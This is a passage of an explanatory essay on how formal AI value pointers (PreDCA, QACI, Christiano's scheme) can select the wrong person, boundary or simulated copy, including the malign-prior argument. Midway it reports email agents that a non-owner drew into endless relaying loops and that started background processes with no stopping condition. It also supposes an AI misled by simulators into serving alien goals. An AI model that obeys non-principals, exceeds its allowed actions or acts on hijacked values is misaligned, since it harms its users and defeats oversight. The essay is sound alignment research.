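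A minimum score can exclude the parrot. If Alice scores 20, as in the earlier example, the parrot 8 and the assistant 15, a minimum of 17 leaves only Alice. But a minimum can exclude the assistant only while software scores lower than people. Next year's assistant might score 25, and any minimum high enough to exclude it would exclude Alice too. Removing the assistant from the laptop before the launch is much safer than adjusting the minimum.

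### When every close agent counts as a user

The later version of the scheme is now called "computational superimitation", according to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. It counts every agent whose causal connection to the AI is tight enough to pass a threshold as a user, rather than selecting only the closest agent. The AI discards any hypothesis about the world that contains no users or more than one. This stops a rival, such as someone simulating the AI's world, from displacing Alice merely by being slightly closer to the AI than she is. Alice would still pass the threshold, so the AI would discard the hypothesis because it contained two users.

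With the threshold at 3,000 bits, the AI keeps the true account of the first launch, in which only Alice passes, and of the second, in which only Ben passes. So the new rule makes the same mistake as the old one whenever the wrong person pays attention and the right one doesn't. If both are distracted and take in 2,000 bits each, nobody passes and the AI discards the true account.

A third launch, in which Alice and Ben share the terminal, is more troubling because the AI discards the true hypothesis. Alice takes in 4,500 bits and Ben 4,000, so both pass. Discarding the hypothesis prevents an arbitrary choice between them, but the AI then chooses the policy that does best across the remaining hypotheses.

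Before discarding anything, the AI might divide its belief like this:

- 98%: Alice and Ben both read the screen.
- 0.5%: Ben was a life-size video image, so only Alice qualifies.
- 1.5%: Alice was asleep behind dark glasses, so only Ben qualifies.

After the AI discards the first hypothesis, Alice's goals have a quarter of the remaining weight and Ben's have three quarters. More evidence of what really happened would not help, because even if it made both false hypotheses a million times less likely, their ratio would still be one to three and the AI would still act only on them. They are also wrong about more than the user's identity. In a world where Ben is a video image, nothing can injure him, so a plan made for that world need not keep him out of danger.

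Designers could add a rule that the AI shuts down if it has discarded more than, say, a tenth of its total belief. Kosoy's published steps, explicitly the simplest version of the scheme, include no such rule. They include an optional round of bargaining among the possible users, which falls back on the policy chosen earlier if they fail to agree. That would give Alice and Ben each a say, but only as they appear in the surviving hypotheses, so the AI would still be planning for a world that doesn't exist. Kosoy assumes a single user for simplicity and leaves groups as an exercise for the reader. Treating Alice and Ben together as one agent would change what the pointer refers to, so the team would have to make that choice deliberately.

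The one-user condition also conflicts with ordinary safety practice. Any sensible team would want several people to watch the first outputs of a powerful AI, and every attentive watcher is a potential second user. Delaying the watchers' video feed by two minutes would solve the problem in this example, because they could not see and react to anything before t = 70 seconds. However, they would be unable to respond to anything on the screen for the first two minutes.

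### Several people's behavior, credited to one

The example in which Ben's coffee orders were credited to Alice showed that a system that learns from behavior can make the same error without using causal cones. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with demonstrations, which are records of what people did, and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) point out in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most of these methods assume all demonstrations share one goal, although real datasets often mix conflicting behavior from several sources.

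Consider a robot that watches where people in the laboratory store samples. Alice makes 60 choices and picks the freezer 58 times. Ben makes 40 and picks the bench 38 times. A common assumption in this field is that people choose noisily, so that the odds of one option over another equal e raised to the difference in reward. The difference is then the natural logarithm of the observed odds:

Alice: ln(58 ÷ 2) = 3.4 in favor of the freezer

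Ben: ln(38 ÷ 2) = 2.9 in favor of the bench

Both together: ln(60 ÷ 40) = 0.4 in favor of the freezer

If the robot attributes all 100 choices to Alice, it concludes that she barely cares whether her samples thaw. It would leave them on the bench for any gain worth more than 0.4. It would then be acting on preferences that neither Alice nor Ben has.

Researchers have worked on this problem since at least 2011, when Babes and colleagues grouped demonstrations by their probable reward functions, as *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) recounts. Their method, expectation-maximization, starts with a guess at each reward function and calculates how probable each demonstration is under each guess. It then refits every reward function, giving more weight to the demonstrations that suit it, and repeats the two steps. This would work very well in the laboratory.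 A visit in which someone chooses the freezer five times in a row has a probability of about 0.84 under Alice's habits and about 0.0000003 under Ben's, so the odds are nearly three million to one that the visit was hers.

But the method labels the groups only "group 1" and "group 2", so someone still has to say which of them is Alice. Many methods also need to be given the number of groups in advance. Mone and colleagues tested assumed numbers of 3, 6 and 12 behaviors against the true number, and found that a wrong assumption made both the grouping and the learned rewards worse. Their alternative groups demonstrations by how similar the behavior looks before looking for a reward that might explain each group. It did better than Ess-InfoGAIL, an established method, without being given the number. However, these methods count modes of behavior, and a mode can reflect a strategy as well as a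 goal, so Alice may be counted as two people if she has two ways of working.

*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the Chinese restaurant process to let the number of groups grow with the data. In the standard form of this process, a new demonstration joins an existing group with a probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new group with a probability proportional to a constant. If Ben has 95 demonstrations, Alice has 4 and the constant is 1, the next demonstration has a 95% chance of being credited to Ben before its content is considered. Distinctive behavior can overcome those odds, but anything that Alice and Ben both do, such as opening the door or logging in, will mostly be credited to Ben.

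Neither approach works well if it treats a whole session as one demonstration and Ben leans over to type three words in the middle of Alice's work. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) assigns an intention to every step, so it could in principle separate Ben's three words from the rest. But it could just as easily attribute them to a brief change in Alice's own aims, unless its observations at each step include something that identifies the typist, such as a fingerprint reading from the keyboard.

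People with the same values can behave differently. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who want the same thing but look different distances ahead. If a result is worth 8 today or 10 tomorrow, someone who multiplies tomorrow's value by 0.9 will wait, and someone who multiplies it by 0.7 will not. A method that assumes the wrong multiplier may rule out the true reward function. It could then lead us to conclude that Alice and Ben have different goals when they differ only in patience.

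These are all learned pointers. Training fits a reward function to data, and no definition specifies whom the designers meant. Their success rates don't apply to formal pointers, because none of these studies tested Kosoy's causal rule or anything like it.

### Whose instructions is a language model reading?

Companies train language models partly on many people's judgments about which of two answers is better. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* treats learning from these judgments as a problem of cause and effect, and warns that factors specific to individual users can confound the results. For example, suppose Alice judges only answers about chemistry and prefers short ones, while Ben judges only answers about poetry and prefers long ones. A model may learn that chemistry calls for short answers, when the preference for short answers is really Alice's. It would then give Ben short answers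 about chemistry, although he prefers long ones.

A deployed model may also have to distinguish its owner from everyone else who writes to it. Bau Lab (2026) published case studies of AI agents with access to email. In one, someone other than the owner drew two agents into an endless loop of relaying messages to each other. The agents also readily started background processes with no stopping condition. A case study can't show how often this happens, and two different faults could explain the outcome. The agents may have mistaken this person for their owner, which would be an error of reference, or they may have identified the person correctly and followed the instructions anyway.

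*A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7* describes an informal test that comes closer to isolating the first fault. A Finnish researcher gave Anthropic's model samples of their own English writing and asked who wrote them. The model identified some exactly and failed on others. In the near misses, it seemed to notice only that the author was Finnish, and guessed one of two other writers. These resemble Ben's victories in the laboratory, because the model chose a neighbor who fitted the clues it had picked up. The test covered one author and used writing samples rather than instructions, so it gives no error rate for a model following instructions.

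A team that relies on such a model can measure the model's error rate. It could send the same hundred instructions from Alice's account, from Ben's account, and from Ben's account with Alice's name at the bottom. Each time, it would ask the model who sent the message. If the model names the wrong sender, its pointer has failed. If it correctly names Ben but still carries out an instruction that only Alice may give, the fault is in its rules about whom to obey.

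## Checking where the person ends: parts, tools and institutions

A rule that correctly selects Alice rather than Ben can still get her boundaries wrong. It may include her laptop, her colleagues or the whole laboratory, or it may pick out only a single drive inside her head. These mistakes are harder to spot than a mix-up with Ben because the result always includes at least part of Alice.

### Everything between the question and the answer

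Leake and Persson define QACI's referent as whatever turns the question into the answer. That includes Alice's brain, but also the laptop, the writing assistant, Ben's advice over lunch and every web page she opens, so the definition does not separate Alice from the tools and people she relies on.

In *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan*, Leake explains that QACI searches for files rather than agents because PreDCA's search might return a nearby fly, or the process of evolution, instead of the user. A large random file is much easier to identify. But locating two files precisely does not determine which things between them count as Alice. Leake also suggests an interval of about a week instead of the basic version's single day, which gives other people and machines more time to influence what she writes.

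Some of that influence is welcome. Alice needs a laptop to send an answer, and she will make fewer mistakes if she can look things up. But the definition allows every other influence equally. One open problem Leake lists is what to do if somebody launches an unaligned superintelligence during the interval. If that system wrote the answer, the formula would treat it as the user's.

The signature on the answer doesn't help much here. It is a deliberately hard-to-compute hash of the answer combined with the question, and anyone who has both and enough computing power can produce it. It links the answer to the question but doesn't show who gave the answer. A secret key would be better if only Alice could use it, but any software on her laptop could probably use a key stored there.

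Leake's remedy for accidents, such as a truck hitting the user halfway through the week, is redundancy. The user can set up a large network of queries in which later ones detect that an earlier one has failed and continue with the rest. If one week in a hundred goes wrong by chance, 1,000 queries still leave about 990 good ones. But all the queries rerun the same week with a different question, so an assistant on Alice's laptop that nudges her wording in one run will also be there in the other 999.

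Before launch, a team can measure how much Alice's conclusions depend on her assistant. She answers 40 practice questions, half with her usual assistant and half with a competitor's, and judges compare the results without knowing which assistant she used. If switching assistants changes her conclusions more than they ordinarily vary from week to week, the assistant is effectively part of the referent. The team can then remove it or decide that it belongs there.

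### The whole universe, plus an address

Christiano's scheme searches for the shortest program that reproduces Alice's measurements. An obvious candidate is a model of her brain. Another is a simulation of the entire universe, together with the location of her laboratory and a routine that converts the simulated physics there into scanner files.

The address is surprisingly short. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic meters and is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. To pick out one cubic meter and one second takes:

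log₂(4 × 10^80) + log₂(4 × 10^17) ≈ 268 + 58 = 326 bits

That is about 41 characters of plain text. A brain has about 100 trillion connections between its neurons, so a model that uses one bit for each needs 10^14 bits. If the laws of physics, the initial state of the universe and the readout routine fit into a million bits, the model of the universe is shorter than the model of the brain by almost 10^14 bits.

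The simulated universe contains Alice, and the program fits the recordings perfectly, but it is useless for predicting her answer to anything else. The definition later has to show the chosen program things that Alice never saw, so the program needs an input. The universe simulation already contains everything she saw that week and reproduces her reactions without reading any input. Code for reading one would make the program longer without improving its match, so the shortest version leaves it out. When somebody gives it a new question, it returns the same files as before.

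Christiano's warning applies to a deterministic universe with a short description. If physics involves chance, the program must also record enough chance outcomes to specify a history that contains Alice. If that takes 10^15 bits, the brain model would be the shorter program. Nobody knows how many bits it would take, so which referent the scheme picks depends on an unsettled question in physics.

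Penalizing running time is a natural repair, but the size of the penalty matters. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations. A penalty of one bit per doubling adds only 399 bits for that many operations, which is trivial next to 10^14. A hard limit works better. If simulating a brain for a week takes around 10^22 operations, a limit of 10^30 easily allows a simulation of Alice but rules out one of the universe. Christiano thought that changes like these might address particular hazards, but he saw no general solution.

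The limit also allows a program that roughly simulates the laboratory. Alice's recordings contain Ben's voice and the hum of the freezer, so a program that has to reproduce all of D must model both. To avoid this, the team can require the program to reproduce only Alice's brain scans and the keystrokes known to be hers, and supply everything else as input. This means drawing the boundary by hand, which they should probably do anyway.

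### When a part of the person wins

A boundary around a whole human can also be too wide. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that is part of the physical world has to reason about itself and its parts. Those parts may have different goals.

Wei Dai's 2009 forum post *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* offers a toy case for testing any method of extracting someone's values. Its imaginary agent consists of a master, the unconscious mind, and a slave, the conscious mind. The master wants health, sex, status and power. It can't act directly but controls the slave by giving it pleasure and pain and by rewriting its ultimate goals. The master might make the slave obsessed with number theory because mathematicians can win status, and years later switch the obsession to politics. The slave does all the talking and sincerely denies any interest in status.

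Dai asks whose preferences we should extract and considers three options: treat the agent as a whole, which makes the master's values the real ones and the slave's merely a means to them; use the slave's values alone; or find a compromise. The slave is conscious and makes the day-to-day decisions, which favors using its values, but those values keep changing, so the result would depend on when we extracted them.

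The amount of data may affect what a formal pointer picks out. One week of recordings shows Alice devoted to chemistry, and "wants to do chemistry" explains them well. Forty years of recordings might show chemistry, then politics, then philanthropy. A rule that prefers short descriptions could then attribute all three to a desire for status, because one desire takes fewer bits to describe than three. If the team meant Alice as she understands herself, the additional data would have made the pointer pick out the wrong target.

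PreDCA's agency score, which is skill at reaching a goal (g) minus the goal's length in bits (K(U)), can err in both directions. All the numbers here except Alice's are new inventions:

| Candidate | g | K(U) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Alice with her laptop | 56 | 30 | 26 |
| The laboratory and its staff | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| Alice's thirst | 40 | 12 | 28 |

The laptop raises the score because Alice runs the laboratory better with it, and the description of her goal doesn't get any longer. Her thirst ranks first, even though it is less capable than Alice, because its goal, "keep the blood's salt level steady", is very short.

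Kosoy's test for closeness to the AI would eliminate the thirst, which doesn't see the screen. But it favors the wider boundary. The AI's random symbols travel from the display to Alice's eyes and then to the visual areas of her brain. Information about a random signal can shrink along such a chain but never grow, a result known as the data-processing inequality:

I(A; display) ≥ I(A; eyes) ≥ I(A; visual areas)

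A system that includes the display therefore always does at least as well as Alice alone. In the first launch, she took in 4,500 of 5,000 bits because she looked away for six seconds, while "Alice with her laptop" took in all 5,000. Under the later version of the scheme, both would pass a threshold of 3,000 bits, so the AI would count two users and discard an accurate account of a launch in which Alice was alone. The formula needs a rule for overlapping candidates.

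### The goal of acting exactly as this brain acts

PreDCA can also find the right boundary but give what is inside it the empty goal mentioned earlier, "act exactly as this brain acts". When random policies are equally likely, that goal can get a positive score, but it does harm only if it also scores higher than Alice's real goals. Counting bits shows when that happens.

Suppose a policy consists of N yes-or-no choices, and Alice's real goals settle a fraction f of them while leaving the rest open. A random policy then serves her real goals as well as she does with a probability of 2^(−fN), and copies her exactly with a probability of 2^(−N). Let B be the length of a description of her brain and K the length of her real goals. The two scores are:

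real goals: fN − K

empty goal: N − B

The empty goal wins when (1 − f)N is greater than B − K. If f is 0.6, B is 10^14 bits and K is a million bits, N must exceed about 2.5 × 10^14 bits.

Whether Alice reaches that threshold depends on what counts as a choice. If N counts only the choices she actually makes, she would need nearly 8,000 years, even at 1,000 yes-or-no choices a second. But PreDCA compares policies, and a policy specifies a response to every situation that could arise, including those that never do. Forty-eight yes-or-no signals can arrive in 2^48 combinations, or about 2.8 × 10^14. A policy with one choice for each combination already exceeds the threshold, so if N counts those choices, the empty goal wins within a minute.

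An AI that adopted this goal would have no reason to cure Alice's illness, since being ill doesn't stop her from acting like herself. It might well have a reason to keep her from changing.

The repair described earlier, making shorter programs more likely in the random draw, also helps with Alice's thirst, because a program's g can then be at most slightly more than its length in bits. If the control loop behind Alice's thirst fits into 25 bits, its score can't exceed 25 − 12 = 13, which is below Alice's 20. The repair doesn't help with the laptop, because Alice with her laptop takes more bits to describe than Alice alone and so has a higher limit.

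### Why there may be no neutral boundary

These repairs assume that there is a correct boundary which the formula failed to identify. Two well-known philosophical arguments cast doubt on this assumption.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers compare two people on their way to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she searched her memory, and that his notebook is part of his mind. They don't extend this to every tool; the notebook qualifies because it is constantly at hand, Otto trusts it automatically, and he wrote the entries because he had accepted them.

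Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that being connected to a mind doesn't make something part of it. That is right, but it leaves open what does. Alice's laboratory notebook would easily meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions. Her writing assistant is also always available, and she accepts most of its suggestions without thinking, but it fails the last condition because it produces sentences she never endorsed. An engineer could reasonably exclude both, include both, or include only the notebook.

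Modelling only the brain can also misidentify what a person values. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* imagines a superintelligence that first encounters a human whose brain is wired up for constant pleasure, and concludes that humans value pleasant brain states. Had it first met humans in their ancestral environment, it might have concluded that they value nutritious food or healthy babies. The brains are basically the same in both cases. The commenter argues that desires function through interaction with the world, so a model of the brain alone leaves out part of what makes them desires for one thing rather than another. This is a difficulty for MetaEthical.AI, which starts from finished models of brains, although its models of the surrounding world may supply some of what is missing.

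The other argument concerns groups. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organization can be an agent with judgments that needn't match those of its members. Their central example is a puzzle about majority votes. In a laboratory version, three people must decide whether to publish a result, and they agree that they should publish only if the reagent was pure and the freezer stayed cold.

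| | Was the reagent pure? | Did the freezer stay cold? | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Employer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. To be consistent, the laboratory might adopt a policy of voting on the conditions and then drawing the conclusion. It would then publish, although two of the three people involved think it shouldn't. A selection rule that looks for coherent goals could score the laboratory as more coherent than any simple average of its staff, and pick the laboratory as the one to serve.

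*ai alignment at which abstraction level* extends the point to the nested layers of living things, questioning why designers should take values from the layer of individual humans. Always choosing the outermost optimizer would select evolution, while always choosing the innermost would select the Python programs that people write. The post favors leaving humans out of the top-level specification, partly because a complicated specification is hard to verify. An AI could model people later, as a means to a more simply stated goal. That may be good engineering advice, but it doesn't help a team whose stated goal is to serve Alice.

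### What formal tests for agents can settle

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg describe a system either as a device, by how its outputs follow from its inputs, or as an agent, by the function it optimizes. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is, given the system's behavior. They tried this on the paths of an object in a toy grid world.

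Suppose a cart carries samples to the freezer. Describing it as a device takes 20 bits, plus 10 for each new arrangement of the furniture. Describing it as an agent with the goal "reach the freezer" takes 45 bits in total. Before anyone moves the furniture, the device description is 25 bits shorter. After three rearrangements, the device description takes 50 bits, 5 more than the agent description, so the odds are 32 to 1 that the cart is an agent.

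This would be a sensible way to separate Alice from the thermostat. However, somebody has to specify the system's inputs and outputs before the calculation can begin, and that choice already fixes the boundary. Alice, Alice with her laptop, and the laboratory could all count as agents.

*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, instead defines an agent causally, as roughly a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. Testing for this requires interventions, or a causal model good enough to predict their results, so a week of passive recordings isn't enough. If Alice learned that her emails were going straight to the trash, she would call instead. The assistant, whose training is over, would keep drafting emails as before, so it looks like a tool.

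But if the company that trains the assistant had known from the start that nobody would receive the emails, it would have trained a different assistant. If the test includes the training, the assistant looks like the product of an agent at least, and perhaps like an agent itself. The test could also detect Dai's master. If Alice's interest in chemistry slowly faded after chemistry stopped bringing status, something in her would have adapted, whatever she said about her motives. The test would then have found two agents, Alice and something inside her, and would give no reason to prefer either.

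*Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, a 2025 paper by David Abel and colleagues, argues that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a frame of reference, including a choice of where the system ends. If that is right, a better detector won't find Alice's boundary for the team, because the detector needs that boundary as an input.

The pointer needs a boundary that sorts cases in a way the team accepts, even if that boundary isn't neutral. People agree about who owes whom money without first settling whether a notebook can be part of a mind. The team can write down many of the cases in advance. For Alice, the team might list her memory, eyesight and handwritten notes as part of her, Ben's advice as something that may influence her but isn't part of her, and the assistant as something that may neither influence her nor count as part of her. Her thirst is part of her, but the pointer must never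 treat it as the whole person.

An auditor can then run the selection rule on each item, adding or removing one component at a time, and compare the answers. If they disagree, either the formula or the list is wrong, and only the authors can say which. This works for the cases they thought of, but if Alice buys something like a brain implant two years later, the formula will give an answer that nobody has approved, unless the definition fixes her boundary as it was during the recorded week.

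## Checking for copies and simulations of the person

A selection rule can find Alice and draw the right boundary around her but still return the wrong instance, because there may be a living Alice in the laboratory and a simulated one on somebody's computer. A simulation is a copy if it responds as Alice would to every input the pointer uses, and a counterfeit if it fits the week of recordings but responds differently to some of those inputs.

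Copies are usually harmless because they give the same answers. If a rule gives 60% of the weight to the living Alice and 40% to a copy, the goal comes to:

U(w) = 0.6 × V(Alice, w) + 0.4 × V(copy, w) = V(Alice, w)

The result would be the same if the copy had all the weight. Kosoy accepts this for PreDCA, which treats any program functionally equivalent to an uploaded human as that human. In the theory behind PreDCA, the number of times a universe runs a given program isn't well defined, so a thousand copies of Alice would carry no more weight than one.

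If the 40% belongs to a counterfeit of Alice, 40% of the goal is someone else's. The counterfeit can't be detected from the recordings, because it fits them as well as she does.

Agreement on one answer is very weak evidence of a copy. Martín Soto's 2022 critique of PreDCA illustrates this with two programs. One searches for a model of a mathematical theory, which would show that the theory is consistent. The other simulates a person in a room with a computer that searches for a contradiction in the theory and shocks the person if it finds one. This program reports whether the person screamed. If one of the two searches is bound to succeed, each program's answer can be inferred from the other's, yet only one program contains a person. Kosoy replied that a simulation of the room also computes everything else the person does, and the AI can check for those outputs too. For QACI, a copy would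 have to agree with Alice on every question the definition might insert, which is far more than anyone could test.

A perfect simulation of Alice's brain can still give answers she wouldn't give, if somebody controls what it sees. In the 2011 essay on formal specifications, Christiano warned that a simulator with far greater resources than a person could work out what that person would say. If it could also alter the person's surroundings, it could control the result of an experiment without the person noticing. For example, it might show the simulated Alice a forged letter from her sister just before she answers. Her reaction would be sincere, but the living Alice never received the letter and would have answered differently.

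### Why short descriptions may lead to simulators

Nobody in our world has to build a simulation for this to be a problem. According to the malign-prior argument, which Christiano originated, a rule that prefers short descriptions may select simulators by itself. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets it out for the task of predicting what a particular human will type. (The Solomonoff prior is a version of the universal prior.) Applied to Alice, the argument goes:

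1. The rule looks for short programs that reproduce her keystrokes, and doesn't care how long they take to run.
2. Some very short programs generate entire universes, and agents evolve in some of these.
3. The agents study their physics, find that it is simple, and realize that programs like the one generating their universe carry a lot of weight in the prior.
4. Some of them want influence elsewhere. They work out where other civilizations use the prior to make important decisions, such as whose values an AI should serve, and they simulate those places accurately.
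5. They write their predictions of Alice's keystrokes somewhere in their universe that a short program would be likely to read. While the predictions are right, that program remains a candidate.
6. When the decision comes, they write whatever suits them.

The second step sounds the least plausible, so Xu estimates how many bytes of code it would take. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbors are on. Programmers competing to write the shortest version have needed between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows another 8 bytes for a starting pattern that might lead to intelligent life and 2 for an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals. Leaving plenty of room for error, Xu estimates that a program for a universe of agents would take 10 to 1,000 bytes. Nobody has grown intelligent life from such a pattern,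 so the estimate is partly a guess about biology.

The shortest description of Alice's keystrokes can involve another universe, odd as that may seem. Xu compares this to an imaginary programming language that requires every letter of code to appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any long program in that language is to write one awkward command that means "run the following text as ordinary Python", and then write ordinary Python. Any safety features of the awkward language are lost, because nearly all of the program runs as Python.

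A direct simulation of our universe needs the full address of Alice's keyboard. The simulators can use a shorter address because they target only places where somebody is making an important decision using a version of the prior that favors the simulators' universe. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. At the high end, this reduces the number of candidate places by a factor of 10^12 and shortens the address by log₂(10^12), or about 40 bits.

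Here is how the two programs might compare. All the numbers except the 40 bits are invented:

| Part of the program | Direct simulation | Through simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and starting state | 3,000 bits | 3,000 bits |
| Address of Alice's keyboard | 400 bits | 360 bits |
| Place where the simulators write | none | 15 bits |
| One civilization in 1,000 tries this | none | 10 bits |
| Total | 3,400 bits | 3,385 bits |

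The simulators lead by 15 bits, or 32,768 to 1. If their physics took 20 more bits to describe, they would be 5 bits behind, and the direct simulation would win by 32 to 1. An error of 20 bits in 3,000 would therefore reverse the result, and nobody can estimate these quantities nearly that precisely.

To predict Alice's typing, a program needs only a way to read something out of the simulators' universe. In Christiano's 2012 scheme, the winning program must also accept new questions, which was already difficult for simulations of our own universe. QACI and PreDCA face the problem in a different form, because simulators appear in their hypotheses about which universe the AI is in.

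### A being that only looks human

Kosoy thinks the problem is not limited to AIs that use the universal prior. Any realistic AI has to reason about a world much larger than itself. If the AI finds good reason to believe that an alien superintelligence, which Kosoy calls Mu, has a strong motive to simulate it, the AI should believe that it is probably in Mu's simulation.

An AI that already knows its goal could accept this and carry on as before. Its decisions matter far more outside the simulation, so it can act as if it were outside. A value-learning AI is in a worse position because it is still learning its goal from someone's behavior. Kosoy suggests that Mu would persuade such an AI that the person in front of it is a "muman", something that pretends to be human but has Mu's values.

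In the earlier tea-or-coffee example, suppose the AI starts out thinking it four times as likely that Alice is a muman as that she is human. Both hypotheses say that she will order coffee 90% of the time. After 1,000 orders, the odds are:

4 × (0.9 ÷ 0.9)^(coffee orders) × (0.1 ÷ 0.1)^(tea orders) = 4

The AI now knows a lot about her taste in drinks but still gives 80% of the weight to Mu's goals. A reader asked Kosoy why the AI couldn't ignore simulation hypotheses, since an AI in the real world would then learn the right values. That would work if someone could formally define which hypotheses to ignore. The reader agreed that they had overlooked this difficulty.

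A counterfeit can take even less computation than a muman. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes an AI called the Oracle that predicts the outcomes of decisions. Humanity asks it whether the president will look back with approval on a war against some aliens, or on giving in to their demands. The Oracle reasons that simulations of such moments could outnumber the real ones by millions to one, and that the simulators, who probably share the aliens' values, would reward surrender with a message of approval. It therefore recommends surrender. When a farmer from a surrendered planet protests, the Oracle answers that the farmer probably doesn't exist beyond the one sentence it has just heard.

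The Oracle's reply to the farmer is the most worrying part of the story for anyone designing a value pointer. The simulation of Alice's laboratory that takes the least computation contains only her files. An AI that believes it is in such a simulation has no Alice to serve, only the simulators who wrote the files.

Matolcsi blames the Oracle's mistake mainly on asking for probabilities instead of weighing each possibility by how much depends on it. Whoever controls the real universe controls far more than anyone in a simulation that takes little compute, so the real case should get most of the weight even if it is improbable. This is good advice for someone who already knows what they value, but an AI that is still looking for Alice doesn't yet have the values it would need to judge how much depends on each case.

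This version of the argument also doesn't need a universe with unusually short laws. The simulators may live in a universe much like ours and run more simulations, so measuring description length in a different language wouldn't remove them. (The number of fakes needed to outweigh a real person depends on the weighting rule.) Matolcsi nevertheless doubts that any of this will matter in practice, at least in the medium term.

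### Could the simulators control what the program outputs?

One objection is that a deceptive program, which predicts Alice correctly and then switches to serving somebody else, should be longer than one that never switches. This is true if the program contains the switch. "Follow Alice until noon on Friday, then follow Mu" has to specify a time, and picking one second out of a century takes about 32 bits. Xu answers that the simulators decide for themselves when to deviate, so the program doesn't have to specify the time.

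Another objection is that simulators with different aims might cancel each other out. If counterfeits held 99% of the weight in a weighted mixture but their preferences summed to the same total for every outcome, Alice's 1% would decide everything. A rule that keeps only the best candidate would not protect her this way, because one of the counterfeits would win. Xu doubts that cancellation would happen, because one especially simple universe might dominate, or few simulators might care about the same decision.

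Michael Cohen made a deeper objection in 2021, arguing that the simulators couldn't know what to write. The program can be treated as a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The simulators live on its work tapes, and it writes its predictions on an output tape that it can never read. Nothing on the output tape can affect the work tapes, so the simulators can't tell which part of their universe the machine outputs, or whether a given state is written as a 0 or a 1. In Cohen's example, a machine with ten internal states has 80 output instructions, each of which could be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". That makes 3^80 combinations, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, more than three times the 40 bits that the simulators saved.

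Cohen also thought they would have little reason to try. If their universe is running only because its output has matched somebody's data so far, a deliberate error might end it.

Christiano replied that the simulators don't need to know the output rule. They could write out Alice's keystrokes, followed by the ending they want, in pulses of light, using one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A machine that reads the frequencies the wrong way around will get her keystrokes wrong from the first bit and lose its weight. Any machine that still fits the data will output the ending they intended.

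Christiano's comparison depends on whether more short programs read something a civilization has arranged for them to read, or read one particular camera on Earth. In a universe built on the Game of Life, a hard drive would be a scattered pattern of moving cells that takes many bits to pick out. A civilization could put the same data into a single cell over consecutive steps, repeat it in an enormous number of places, and use many codes at once.

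Cohen conceded that writing a 1,000-bit string somewhere makes it slightly more likely to appear in the output, so the inhabitants have some control, but thought this control too crude to be of much use. Cohen also proposed that a short program could take the simulators' shortcut without containing any simulators, by being restricted to places where somebody uses the prior for an important decision. In the table, this would reduce the direct simulation to 3,360 bits plus the description of the shortcut, so it would win if that description took fewer than 25 bits. Christiano expected it to take far more, because describing a prior within itself is cumbersome. Cohen thought the simulators would face much the same overhead, and the two didn't reach agreement.

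Christiano's answer resolves the uncertainty between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show that the simulators win, which still depends on the lengths of programs nobody has written. Value pointers are probably more vulnerable than most uses of the prior, because a keystroke log in a laptop's memory is so hard to specify starting from the laws of physics. The more bits it takes to specify the log directly, the more easily the simulators can offer a shorter description.

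### Does it help that nobody can compute the prior?

No program can compute the universal prior exactly. In August 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist objected to the malign-prior argument on this basis, because if the simulators live in computable universes, they can't calculate the prior they are trying to influence.

Matolcsi answered the general objection in a footnote that November, arguing that the simulators can live in universes like ours and that the Oracle only has to make reasonable guesses about what else exists. The people who rely on the prior can't compute it either, so they must run an approximation, which simulators could study. But Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that computable approximations to the prior don't always converge, so simulators who prepared for one might have little influence over another. Uncomputability therefore makes the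 simulators' task harder but not impossible.

Limiting the programs' length and running time makes the prior computable and preserves a useful guarantee. Over all the data, the resulting predictor's total error exceeds that of any program within the limits by no more than roughly that program's length in bits. But the guarantee covers only the total, and simulators would need the predictor to make only one confident error, on the question that matters most. If a good model of Alice takes 10,000 bits, and a confident error made at odds of a million to one adds about 20 bits to the total, the predictor could make 500 such errors and still satisfy the guarantee.

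For a formal value pointer, even that one error might carry no penalty. QACI relies on Alice's answer to a question she never received. Nobody observes that answer, so a wrong prediction of it never counts as an error, however strict the guarantee is.

Cole Wyeth initially rejected the malign-prior argument, reasoning that if the prior gave serious weight to being in a simulation, then people should too, and nobody would have been attacked. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of posts on the debate, dates Wyeth's change of mind to April 2025. Conversations with several researchers, including Kosoy, had drawn Wyeth's attention to the fact that the prior doesn't assume its observations come from a computer built to make predictions. Under the prior, they might as easily come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The prior therefore gives too little probability to observations from such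 a computer. A hypothesis with simulators has an advantage because it explains these observations, since simulators would only bother to simulate decision-makers.

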